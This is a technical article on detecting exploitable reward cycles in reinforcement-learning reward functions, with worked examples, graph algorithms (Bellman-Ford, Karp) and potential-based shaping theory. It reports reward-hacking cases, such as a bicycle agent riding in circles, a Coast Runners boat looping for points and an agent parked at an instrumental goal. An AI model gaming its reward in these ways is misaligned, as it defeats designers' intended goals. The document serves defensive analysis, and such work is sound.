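# Checking a reward function for exploitable cycles when the task itself has not been specified

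## Reward, cycles and what a check can certify

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring what it does. A reward function scores each step with a positive or negative number. Over many runs, the agent shifts towards whatever behaviour collects the highest total. Designers often add rewards for steps on the way to a goal, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take impractically long to get there by chance. But if the agent can go back and collect an added reward again, repeating that step may bring in more than finishing the task, and a well-trained agent will then keep repeating it.

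Several automated checks look for such loops by searching a model of the environment, analysing the reward code, or comparing recorded runs with a measure of success. All of them face the same difficulty, because a loop that earns reward may be either a flaw or the whole task. For example, circling the depot all night is a failure for a delivery robot but correct behaviour for a guard robot.

### States, rewards and returns

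The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, defines an MDP by five things: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the room a robot stands in. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the route that led there. This matters for loops because an agent that returns to a state has the same choices and rewards as before, so it can repeat whatever earned reward the first time.

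A policy is a rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along a run. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, write it as

U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

up to the last step of the run. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths. With γ = 1 there is no discounting at all, and an endless run can have an infinite return. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

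In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto describe episodic tasks as those that break naturally into episodes, like plays of a game or trips through a maze, each ending in a terminal state. Continuing tasks have no such end, so a designer either discounts future rewards to keep the total finite or judges a policy by its average reward per step. Experimenters often put a step limit on episodic tasks so that an agent that never reaches the terminal state doesn't run forever.

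A cycle is a path that returns to its starting state. It is a rewarding cycle (called a "positive cycle" in some papers) if its undiscounted rewards sum to more than zero. The cycle mean is this sum divided by the number of steps.

Shaping reward is reward that a designer adds to guide learning rather than to state the task. The term comes from animal training. Harutyunyan and colleagues recall that Skinner had to reward any movement toward a lever to get a rat to push it. In an MDP, shaping replaces the reward R with R + F, where F is the added part. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, but the optimal policy may change.

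### The bicycle

The standard example is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn both to keep a simulated bicycle upright and to ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal and did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Their reward function favoured this behaviour, as they acknowledged, and circles of a certain size are also a very stable way to ride a bicycle.

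If an agent travels in a circle centred on the start, with the goal outside the circle, its distance to the goal falls by one diameter and then rises by the same amount on each lap. A radius of 20 metres gives 40 metres of approach per lap, and a radius of 50 metres gives 100. If the agent was rewarded in proportion to its approach and not penalised for moving away, it collected the reward for those metres again on every lap.

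Retellings differ on where the circles were. An online list, *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, puts them near the start, while Forbes and colleagues have the bicycle circling near the goal. The start is what Randløv and Alstrøm described, and it also fits the mechanism better, since a ride around the goal at a constant distance makes no progress and would earn nothing. (The bicycle has had a long afterlife in any case: Sutton and Barto (2018) based the cover design of their second edition on its trajectories.)

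Harutyunyan and colleagues recreated the problem in an example small enough to follow by hand. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and must reach the bottom right corner, where it gets a positive reward; every other move is worth 0. An episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. As a hint, they added a reward of 1 for every move right or down, since those moves lead to the goal. But a step right followed by a step left earns 1 and returns the agent to the same square, so the grid is full of two-step rewarding cycles with a cycle mean of 0.5. They ran 50 trials of 100 episodes each. The agent with this naive hint got worse as training went on, which they attributed to the agent discovering such a cycle. Because more training makes this fault worse, a designer who stops a trial run early may not see it.

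The obvious fix is to subtract reward when the agent undoes its progress. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a benchmark task in which an agent moves to a target, does this. Its distance reward is the previous distance to the target minus the current one, times a constant, so it is negative whenever the agent retreats. Around a closed loop the gains and losses cancel, as long as the target stays put. A bicycle under that rule would have gained no net reward by riding in circles. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved more generally that shaping rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged if they are built from differences in a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state.

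Loops like the bicycle's have appeared in other tasks. Forbes and colleagues mention a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes a boat in the game Coast Runners that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along a race track. The policy that earned the most reward was to go in circles, though the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly.

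In each of these stories, the reader knows the designer's goal. The bicycle story is hard to tell without mentioning the goal the bicycle failed to reach. An automated check may not have this information.

### Three rooms and an exit

A small example shows the difficulty. A robot moves between rooms A, B and C. One-way doors lead from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Room C also has a door to an exit, G, where the episode ends. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, entering B from A adds 1, and entering G adds 5.

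| Move | Payment | Step cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C to G | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

A robot that starts in A and leaves by the shortest route earns 0.9 − 0.1 + 4.9 = 5.7. A lap from A through B and C back to A earns 0.7, so the lap is a rewarding cycle, with a cycle mean of about 0.23. The robot's only real decision is in room C, where it can leave or go round again.

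Without discounting or a step limit, the best policy is to go round forever, because the return grows without bound. There is no best plan among those that eventually leave, because an extra lap before leaving always adds 0.7. With a limit of 30 steps, the best plan is to complete nine laps and exit on the last step, for a total of 12.0. A designer who checked only whether the robot got out would see it succeed every time.

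Discounting changes the robot's best behaviour but not the cycle itself. At γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 4.78 and lapping forever is worth 2.69, so the optimal robot leaves. At γ = 0.99, leaving at once is worth 5.60 and lapping forever is worth 23.67, so the optimal robot never leaves. The optimal behaviour switches at a discount factor of about 0.952. The rewards and the doors therefore determine whether a rewarding cycle exists, but whether an agent will exploit it also depends on the discount factor, any step limit, and what the agent could earn elsewhere.

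Now suppose that two designers have each written this model and this reward, number for number.

The exit designer wants the robot to leave the building. Every route to G passes through B, and the reward at B is only meant to guide a robot that has not yet found the door. For this designer, a lap is the same failure as the bicycle riding in circles.

The patrol designer wants the robot to keep doing laps through the rooms. Each entry into B is worth 1 because B is the room that needs inspecting. A shift may end at G, but in this designer's view a robot that goes straight there for its 5.7 has skipped its patrol.

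In the notation of shaping, the exit designer's task reward R consists of the step penalty and the reward at G, and the shaping reward F is the 1 at B. Under R alone, a lap loses 0.3 and leaving earns 4.7, so a robot maximizing R would not go round. For the patrol designer, F is zero and R is the whole reward. The sum R + F is the same in both cases, and only the sum goes into the file, so a check that uses only the model and the reward must return the same verdict to both designers.

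Real tasks like the patrol are common. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* benchmark task rewards an agent for going round a circle. The reward grows with the agent's speed around the centre and shrinks as the agent strays from the line. Each lap is a rewarding cycle by design, and a robot that does well follows much the same path as the 1998 bicycle.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both kinds of task in one paper. After the grid they turned to cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole balanced, and gave the agent a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. As on the grid, they added the bonus to the task reward, but this agent did much less badly than the one on the grid. They say this is because getting stuck in a positive reward cycle "can be good in cart-pole", where the aim is to keep the episode going as long as possible.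 They add that a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright is optimal for the original task but collects none of the bonus, since the pole never leans. The bonus therefore favours a wobble over perfect balance. A shaping reward can thus change which repeated behaviour the agent settles into, even in a task where repetition is welcome.

### How small a payment is enough

A modest guide can do more than modest harm, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want as a means to something else. The payment at B rewards an instrumental goal for the exit designer and a terminal goal for the patrol designer.

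Marklund and colleagues give an example of an MDP with three states. In the "common state" the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave usually has to wait a long time. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1 per step, followed by the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent may move on or stay put, and it always moves on if it maximises the true average reward. Marklund and colleagues then change the reward that the agent actually optimises so that the instrumental goal gives M/20. If the wait in the common state is long enough, the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal, because receiving M/20 on every step gives a higher average than receiving M rarely. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest that any policy in this MDP can reach.

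The agent's cycle here is a single step, staying put, which earns a reward under the altered numbers and a penalty under the true ones.

Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment sensitive in this way. Some states give high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others give little reward themselves but lead to good things and are easy to revisit. On the exit designer's reading, the three rooms meet both conditions, because G gives its reward once per episode and the agent can return to B every three steps. The theorem covers only their three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. It also assumes that the true reward is known, which lets them call the outcome severe misalignment. Without the true reward, an observer would see only an agent staying in a state that rewards it.

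Such a reward can also arise without anyone writing it by hand, because many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose between single steps with the later consequences in mind, but the learning method assumes they judge only the immediate reward, then with enough data the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. Someone who prefers B to A because B is nearer the exit could therefore unintentionally cause the learned function to reward B.

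### What a check has to work with

A task specification is any statement of what the designer wants that is not contained in the reward function. It may be a success test ("the robot is in G"), a logical formula ("visit B again and again"), or a set of preferences between recorded runs. Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should state what the agent should achieve, not how. If designers followed this advice, the reward would contain the whole task, and they would have little reason to object to a loop that earned more of it. The exit designer's reward at B goes against the advice, as most shaping does, because it rewards how the agent achieves the goal.

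Without a task specification, a checker has the reward and perhaps one or more of three other things.

- **A model.** The reward alone shows that going from A to B pays 1. Only a list of the doors shows that the robot can get back to A and do it again.
- **The code or configuration.** A person or a program can see that the payment at B has no condition such as "first visit only", even if nobody has written down the map of the rooms.
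- **Rollouts**, which are recordings of the agent's runs. They might show a robot entering B nine or ten times in 30 steps. They show what this agent did during these runs, and leave open what a better-trained one would do.

Whatever it works from, a check can end in one of three ways.

A check may find a rewarding cycle, and the cycle itself is then the evidence. For example, confirming that going from A to B to C and back to A gives a total reward of 0.7 only requires adding three numbers.

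The check may prove that no rewarding cycle exists. This is harder than finding one rewarding cycle, because the proof has to cover every cycle in the model. It is easy in the three-room example because the building has only one cycle. If the payment at B were 0.2 instead of 1, a lap would sum to −0.1, and this would be enough to prove that there is no rewarding cycle.

The check may also stop without determining whether an exploitable cycle exists. The search may run out of time, or the reward code may call a function that the analyser can't resolve. The state may also include exact positions and speeds, which practically never recur, so the search finds no closed path along which to add up rewards. An undecided result is not evidence that exploitable cycles are absent unless the check also shows how much of the system it covered.

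A certificate is a statement that a check proves, together with the assumptions it rests on. "No rewarding cycle exists" is incomplete because it leaves out the assumptions. The full certificate would be that, in the MDP with these four doors and these four rewards, no path that returns to its starting state has an undiscounted sum of rewards above zero. If the building has a fifth door, the certificate is still true of the MDP, but it no longer shows whether the building has a rewarding cycle.

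Two kinds of mistake about what the designer wants can follow. One is a false positive, a warning about a cycle that the designer wants. When the check flags the patrol designer's lap, the cycle exists, but the designer wants it. A better algorithm won't remove this false positive, because the algorithm computed correctly.

A missed exploit is an unwanted repeated behaviour that the check does not report. It can come from a false assumption. Suppose the exit designer's model leaves out the door from C to A. The check correctly proves that the model contains no cycle, but the real robot goes round all day. A missed exploit can also occur when every assumption holds. Suppose the reward at B is 0.2 and the exit designer gets a sign wrong, so that entering G gives a reward of −5 instead of 5. A lap now sums to −0.1, and no rewarding cycle exists. With γ = 0.99, going round forever is worth −3.27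 from A and leaving is worth −5.00, so the optimal robot never leaves the building, even though it loses reward on every lap.

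## Searching a known finite model for rewarding cycles

A designer who has a complete model can find out for certain whether it contains a rewarding cycle. The model must have a finite number of states, and each action in a given state must always lead to the same next state. Under those conditions the question is an old one about graphs, and a computer can answer it without training an agent. (If chance affects where an action leads, the agent can't simply choose to follow a cycle, and the search has to change.)

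### Turning the model into a graph

The graph has a node for each state and an arrow for each action, running from the state where the agent acts to the state it reaches. Each arrow is labeled with the reward for that move. The three-room example has four nodes and four arrows, and no arrow leaves G because the episode ends there.

Each node must be a full state, including everything the reward depends on. Suppose the exit designer changes the code so that B gives a reward of 1 only on the first visit. On the old graph the lap still sums to 0.7, so the search would report a rewarding cycle that no longer exists. The correct graph has two copies of each room, one for before the reward is given and one for after. A robot that starts in "A, unrewarded" comes back to "A, rewarded", which is a different node, and every later lap loses 0.3. Ng and colleagues had the same issue in a grid where the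 agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, so they added the flags collected so far to the state. Each yes-or-no fact that the reward depends on can double the number of nodes.

### Finding a cycle with Bellman-Ford

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight from one node to every other node. To use it, the checker gives each move a weight equal to its reward with the sign changed. The move from A to B then has a weight of −0.9, and a rewarding cycle becomes a negative cycle, one whose weights sum to less than zero.

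The algorithm records the lowest total weight found so far for a route from the start to each node. The total is 0 for the start and infinity for every other node at first. In each round, the algorithm checks every arrow and lowers the total for the arrow's end node if taking that arrow gives a smaller one. With n nodes, a route that never repeats a node has at most n − 1 moves, so n − 1 rounds are enough to find the lowest total for such routes. If round n still lowers a total, the new route must repeat a node, and the graph contains a negative cycle.

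In the three rooms, taking the arrows in the order A to B, B to C, C to A, C to G, the costs develop like this:

| Round | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| 2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −6.4 |
| 3 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 | −7.1 |
| 4 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −7.8 |

With four nodes and no rewarding cycle, the costs would settle by round 3. Round 4 lowers them all by another 0.7, the reward for one more lap of the cycle. To recover the cycle, the algorithm records which node each improvement came from. Tracing back from A gives C, then B, then A again.

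The running time is at most proportional to nm, where m is the number of arrows. The 20 × 20 grid on which Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their naive hint has 400 squares and about 1,500 moves between neighbouring squares, so the search needs roughly 600,000 updates, which is trivial. But if the reward also depended on ten yes-or-no facts, n and m could each grow by a factor of 1,024, raising the work to about 600 billion updates. A finite model can therefore be too large to search this way.

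A search from the agent's start state finds only cycles that the agent can reach. To search the whole graph, the checker can set the initial path weight to 0 at every node, but it may then report a cycle in a part of the building that the robot never enters.

### Finding the cycle that pays most per step

Bellman-Ford finds a rewarding cycle if one exists, but not necessarily the most rewarding one. *A Characterization of the Minimum Cycle Mean in a Digraph* (Karp, 1978) gives a method for finding the smallest mean cost of any cycle. Since the costs here are negated rewards, negating the result gives the largest mean reward of any cycle.

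Karp's method uses routes with an exact number of moves. Let F_k(v) be the lowest cost of a route from the start to v with exactly k moves, counting routes that repeat nodes, and let it be infinite if there is no such route. As Righini, in *The minimum mean cycle problem*, sets it out, each value comes from those one move shorter: for every arrow into v, add its cost to F_{k−1} at the node it comes from, and take the lowest result. Karp proved that the smallest cycle mean is

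λ* = min over v of [ max over k from 0 to n − 1 of (F_n(v) − F_k(v)) / (n − k) ].

In a graph with n nodes, a route with n moves must repeat a node, so it contains a cycle. The formula compares this route with shorter routes to the same node and divides the extra weight by the number of extra moves. The graph must be strongly connected, with a route from every node to every other. If it isn't, the checker splits it into strongly connected parts and takes the lowest result.

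In the example, A, B and C form one such part, with n = 3, and G is on no cycle. There is only one route of each length from A, so the only finite values are F₀(A) = 0, F₁(B) = −0.9, F₂(C) = −0.8 and F₃(A) = −0.7. The formula gives (−0.7 − 0) / 3, or about −0.233. Reversing the sign gives a largest cycle mean of about 0.233 in rewards, which matches the lap sum of 0.7 divided by three steps.

Karp's algorithm also takes time proportional to nm, and it can be used to check for a negative cycle, since one exists exactly when λ* is below zero. When the rewards are integers, *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* cites a method by Orlin and Ahuja that takes time proportional to m√n log(nW), where W is the largest absolute value of any reward.

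The cycle mean is more useful than the sum to a designer who wants to repair the reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers every cycle mean by that constant, a fact that Karp uses in his proof. In the three rooms, raising the step penalty by 0.233 would therefore reduce the lap's total reward to zero, and any larger increase would make it negative. The drawback is that the higher penalty also applies to the robot's steps on its way out. The cycle mean also shows how large the fault is, since 0.233 is more than twice the original step penalty, which was meant to discourage wandering.

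### What an empty search proves

If the search finds no rewarding cycle, no run, however long, can have a higher undiscounted return than the best run that never repeats a state. This is because every run consists of a path that repeats no state, plus perhaps some cycles, and removing a cycle whose rewards sum to zero or less can't lower the total. If the agent can reach a rewarding cycle and there is no step limit, its undiscounted return can grow without bound.

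For example, suppose B gives a reward of 0.2 instead of 1. The Bellman-Ford distances now stop changing after the first round, at 0 for A, −0.1 for B, 0 for C and −4.9 for G. The best route out has a total reward of 4.9, and the certificate rules out a higher total for any run from A, however long.

These final costs are also a proof that anyone can check by hand. For every arrow, the reward is no larger than the cost at its start minus the cost at its end. From A to B, for instance, the reward is 0.1 and the difference is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. If someone adds up these inequalities around a cycle, each node's cost appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the right-hand side is zero. There are only four inequalities to check, and nobody has to trust the search program. (Storage functions extend the same idea to systems whose states never exactly recur.)

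The limit on reward does not guarantee that the agent finishes. An agent can stay within the limit and never leave the building, as happened when the exit designer got the sign of G wrong.

### Shaping that cancels around every cycle

A designer who can identify the shaping part of the reward can test that part alone, and more strictly. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) state that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle must sum to exactly zero. A positive sum gives the agent an incentive to loop, while a negative sum may discourage a loop that the task requires, such as a patrol.

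A shaping reward built from differences in a potential Φ always passes the check for rewarding cycles. If each move from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the total for any route is the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. A cycle starts and ends in the same state, so its total is zero.

The reverse also holds if the graph is strongly connected. If every cycle sums to zero, a potential exists, and the checker can construct it by giving one state the potential 0 and every other state the total shaping reward along any route from that first state. All routes to a given state have the same total, because adding the same return path to each one makes a round trip that sums to zero.

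In a graph with one-way routes, testing cycles may not show whether the rewards come from a potential. Suppose two routes lead from A to D and nothing leads back. There is no cycle to test, but one route may earn 5 in shaping rewards and the other nothing, and no potential can produce both totals. To cover such cases, the checker also has to test closed loops that follow some arrows backwards, with the sign of those arrows' rewards reversed. It can do this by assigning potentials outwards from one node, along arrows in either direction, and checking that the reward on every remaining arrow equals the difference between the potentials at its ends. This takes time proportional to n + m, so the stricter test is faster than testing directed cycles alone.

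The exit designer's bonus of 1 at B fails because it is added on each lap and never subtracted. One repair is to set the potential to 1 in B and C and to 0 in A and G. Entering B still earns 1, which gives the robot an early hint, but it now loses 1 when it leaves C, whichever door it takes. A lap totals −0.3 and the route out totals 4.7, the same as without shaping.

The patrol designer uses no shaping, so they pass the test automatically. The test therefore separates two designers with identical reward files, but only because each has said which part of the reward is shaping. That information is a small piece of task specification that searching the graph could not have supplied.

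### The theorem with discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, the potential needs a discount too. The shaping reward becomes

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such an F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities and the task reward. The reason is visible in the sum along a run. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the terms in s₁ cancel. After T steps only

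γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

is left. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing. Every run from the same start then gains or loses the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the agent can't do anything to affect it. All policies keep their order, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

The result predates the paper usually cited for it. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, traces it to a 1975 paper by Porteus, who called it the transformation method. The notes credit Ng and colleagues with a partial converse.

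Episodes that end need an extra condition, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer disappears. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ at the first exit and 100 + 10γ at the second, so it wrongly picks the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. A search for rewarding cycles would miss this error because the example has no cycle.

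Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends only because it has reached a step limit. A designer who uses a shaping formula from a library should therefore check what it does on the last step.

The converse is that only potentials are safe in general. If F doesn't have this form, adding it changes the optimal policies for some model and some task reward. Ng and colleagues had to assume that any state might lead to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave showed in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, provided the graph has "distinguishing actions". This means that if a state can lead to two different states, there are different actions that can lead to each. The three rooms meet this condition because the robot in C chooses its door.

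Under the converse, a payment that isn't potential-based causes trouble for some task reward, but perhaps not for the designer's own. The payment at B isn't potential-based, for example, but at γ = 0.9 the exit designer's robot leaves at once with or without it. A payment that fails the test is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, but it may still be harmless. More changes are safe for a designer who cares about only one task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set.

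### Curl: a local test

With discounting, the sum of rewards around a cycle no longer shows whether shaping is potential-based. Jenner and colleagues offer a test that instead compares two-step paths with the same start and the same end. They call a pair of such paths a diamond, and define the curl of a reward on a diamond as the discounted return of one path minus that of the other. If the reward is potential-based, both paths have a discounted return of γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start), so the curl is zero on every diamond. The name comes from vector calculus, where the gradient of a potential has zero curl.

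Conversely, if every curl is zero, the reward is potential-based, provided that the graph is diamond-complete. A graph is diamond-complete if, whenever two moves leave the same state, the agent can follow each with another move so that both paths reach a common state. A building in which the robot can undo any move in one step always qualifies, because both paths can return to the starting state.

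The three rooms don't qualify. From C the robot can go to A and then B, or it can go to G and stay there, since Jenner and colleagues treat a finished episode as a state that leads only to itself. These two paths never meet, and the graph contains no two different two-step paths with the same start and end. Every reward function on it therefore has zero curl and passes the test, including the one with the payment at B.

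The size of the curl can also mislead. For example, the naive hint gives a reward of 1 for each move right or down on a grid. Moving right then up earns 1, and moving up then right earns γ, so the curl is 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.01, the largest curl of any diamond away from the edges. A programmer who treated values that small as rounding error would discard the only sign of a two-step cycle that earns 1 each time around.

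A more direct test needs no condition on the graph. Jenner and colleagues proved that a bounded reward is potential-based, with a bounded potential, exactly when all endless runs from the same state have the same discounted return. A checker can therefore fix one action in each state, compute the discounted return of the run that follows, and use its negative as the potential Φ. It then compares F with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on each arrow. If the fixed action in C is to leave, the payment at B gives a potential of 0 in C and −1 in A. At γ = 0.99, the move from C to A should then have a shaping reward of −0.99, but the actual shaping reward is 0, so the payment fails the test.

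### How discounting separates the sum from the behaviour

Cycle searches add up undiscounted rewards, while most agents maximise a discounted return. The three rooms have already shown one way in which the two can disagree, since the robot leaves at γ = 0.9 and laps at γ = 0.99. From A, leaving at once is worth

0.9 − 0.1γ + 4.9γ²,

and lapping forever is worth

(0.9 − 0.1γ − 0.1γ²) / (1 − γ³).

The two are equal at a γ between 0.952 and 0.953. The rewards around the lap sum to 0.7 whatever the value of γ, so at γ = 0.9 the search finds a rewarding cycle that an optimal robot would not follow.

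The disagreement can also go the other way, with the search missing a cycle that a discounting agent would repeat. Suppose an agent in state X can either stop for a reward of 0 or move to state Y for a reward of 1, and the only move from Y leads back to X for a reward of −1.05. The cycle sums to −0.05, so the search does not report it. But at γ = 0.9 the penalty arrives one step later and is discounted to 0.945, so each lap from X is worth 0.055. Repeating the cycle forever is worth about 0.29, which beats stopping. A more patient agent would behave better here, because the loop stops being worthwhile once γ exceeds 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

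Adding up discounted rewards around the cycle also doesn't establish whether it is rewarding, because the sum depends on the starting state. Starting from Y, the same lap is worth −1.05 + 0.9 = −0.15.

The undiscounted sum does become reliable as γ approaches 1. Repeating a cycle forever is then worth roughly its cycle mean divided by 1 − γ. For the three rooms at γ = 0.99, this estimate is 23.3, and the true value is 23.7. The estimate for a rewarding cycle grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so if the agent can reach the cycle, repeating it will eventually beat every plan that ends, but this is not guaranteed at γ = 0.9.

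### A false alarm on harmless shaping

The search can also raise an alarm about shaping that provably changes nothing. Suppose that every state in which the episode continues has potential −10, and that γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still then earns

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1

on each step. Standing still is a one-step cycle with a positive sum, and if the task reward is zero the search will report it, along with every other cycle in the model. Yet the optimal policies are the same as before. An agent that stands still forever collects 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 in discounted shaping reward. An agent that ends the episode immediately moves from potential −10 to potential 0 and collects the same 10 at once.

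Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that potential-based shaping guarantees that no cycle yields a net benefit. This is true without discounting. With a discount factor γ < 1, however, a cycle of L steps that starts and ends at state s earns a discounted shaping reward of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever the potential Φ(s) is negative. This benefit cancels only when the shaping rewards are summed over the whole run.

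Negative potentials are common. An obvious way to guide an agent to a target is to use minus the distance as the potential, and Ng and colleagues used minus the distance divided by 0.8 in their grid experiments. They didn't discount, so an agent couldn't earn shaping reward by waiting. With γ = 0.99 and minus the distance in metres as the potential, an agent ten metres from its target would earn 0.1 per step for waiting there. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent can also earn a positive shaping reward for moving away, if the step is small enough. At a potential of −10, the shaping reward is positive for any step that lowers the potential by less than about 0.101. They also recommend shifting the whole potential by a constant to speed up learning, and a shift of −10 at γ = 0.99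 adds 0.1 to the reward for every step.

The same mechanism can hide a real exploit. Suppose the three rooms have their original rewards, plus shaping from a potential that is +30 everywhere except G. At γ = 0.99, each move between rooms now earns 0.3 less, so the lap sums to −0.2 and the search finds no rewarding cycle. But potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, which here is to lap forever.

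It may seem safer to leave the discount out of the shaping formula, so that cycles cancel exactly. Parr notes that people sometimes do this in practice, and the distance reward in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task has this form. However, the theorem no longer applies if the agent itself discounts, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed part is harmless, but the last term is an extra reward for being in states with high potential. Suppose the exit designer keeps the earlier repair, which gives a potential to B and C only, but raises that potential from 1 to 25. The rewards around a lap still sum to −0.3. But at γ = 0.99, lapping forever is worth about 6.7 and leaving is worth about 5.1, so the robot never leaves. The designer must choose between shaping that is guaranteed safe but may make the search report a cycle, and shaping that always cancels around a cycle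 but may change what the agent does.

### Solving the model for its optimal policy

When the designer knows the discount factor, they can test for cycles exactly by computing an optimal policy and following it from the start state. A finite model has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Within n moves, where n is the number of states, the route under this policy either reaches an exit or repeats a state. If it repeats a state, the agent will go around that cycle forever.

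Solving a discounted deterministic model takes no more time, in order of magnitude, than the cycle search. Madani, Thorup and Zwick (2010), in *Discounted Deterministic Markov Decision Processes and Discounted All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, do it in time proportional to mn, the same bound as Karp's. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, proved that the simplex method, a general-purpose algorithm for linear programming, needs a number of steps at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however close γ is to 1. The two problems are closely related. *Dantzig's pivoting rule for shortest paths, deterministic MDPs* shows how to find the cycle with the lowest cost per unit of time by solving a discounted model.

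The solution also shows how close a loop comes to being optimal. Let V*(s) be the best return available from state s. As Ng and colleagues observed, using V* as the potential reduces the best return from every state to zero. Müller and Kudenko describe the result: each optimal action then earns exactly 0, and every other action earns less. For the three rooms, with their original rewards, the shaped values are:

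| Move | At γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to A | −0.70 | 0 |
| C to G | 0 | −18.43 |

At γ = 0.99, the three moves with zeros form the lap, and leaving it would reduce the robot's discounted return by 18.43. At γ = 0.9, the moves with zeros lead out of the building, and one detour back to A would reduce the return by only 0.70. These numbers don't change if the designer adds potential-based shaping, so neither the −10 nor the +30 constant would mislead anyone who read them.

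The cycle search is still useful. The optimal policy depends on the discount factor, which designers often change during a project. The robot that leaves at γ = 0.9 will start lapping if someone raises γ to 0.96 to help it plan further ahead, and the search can reveal that cycle before the change is made. Without discounting or a step limit, a solver's estimates for the three rooms keep growing, and the search identifies the cycle responsible.

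Loops that an optimal agent would avoid also matter because a partly trained agent may follow them. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as if it had no shaping but had started with the potential added to its estimates of each action's value. Poor initial estimates can delay learning for a long time. When Müller and Kudenko used V* itself as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, agents whose initial estimates were all −1 or all 1 still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. The theorem that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies applies to the end of learning, and a designer may stop training well before that.

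## Searching for rewarding loops when transitions are random

In many models, an action can lead to more than one state, for example when a wheel slips or a door sticks. A search for rewarding cycles then gives false alarms, because it treats every arrow in the graph as a move the agent can choose.

Suppose pressing a button in a lobby sends a robot to one of two rooms with equal probability. It gains 1 on the way back from the first room and loses 2 on the way back from the second. Bellman-Ford reports a rewarding cycle because the transition graph contains one with a total reward of 1. But the robot can't choose which room it enters, and on average it loses 0.5 per press. Chance can also stop the robot from repeating a cycle, if one of the moves sometimes ends the episode.

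Finding no rewarding loops still proves that total reward is limited, even in the luckiest run, as long as the graph has an arrow for every possible outcome.

### End components

When transitions are random, an end component takes the place of a cycle. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, one or more permitted actions. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) states that the permitted actions must connect every state in the set to every other, and that none may have any chance of leading outside the set. An agent that takes only these actions is therefore certain to stay in the set forever.

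End components are the right thing to search for because, under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often in an endless run form an end component with probability 1. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) relies on this known result. In the lobby example, the end component contains the lobby and both rooms, so we can't count the good outcome without the bad one.

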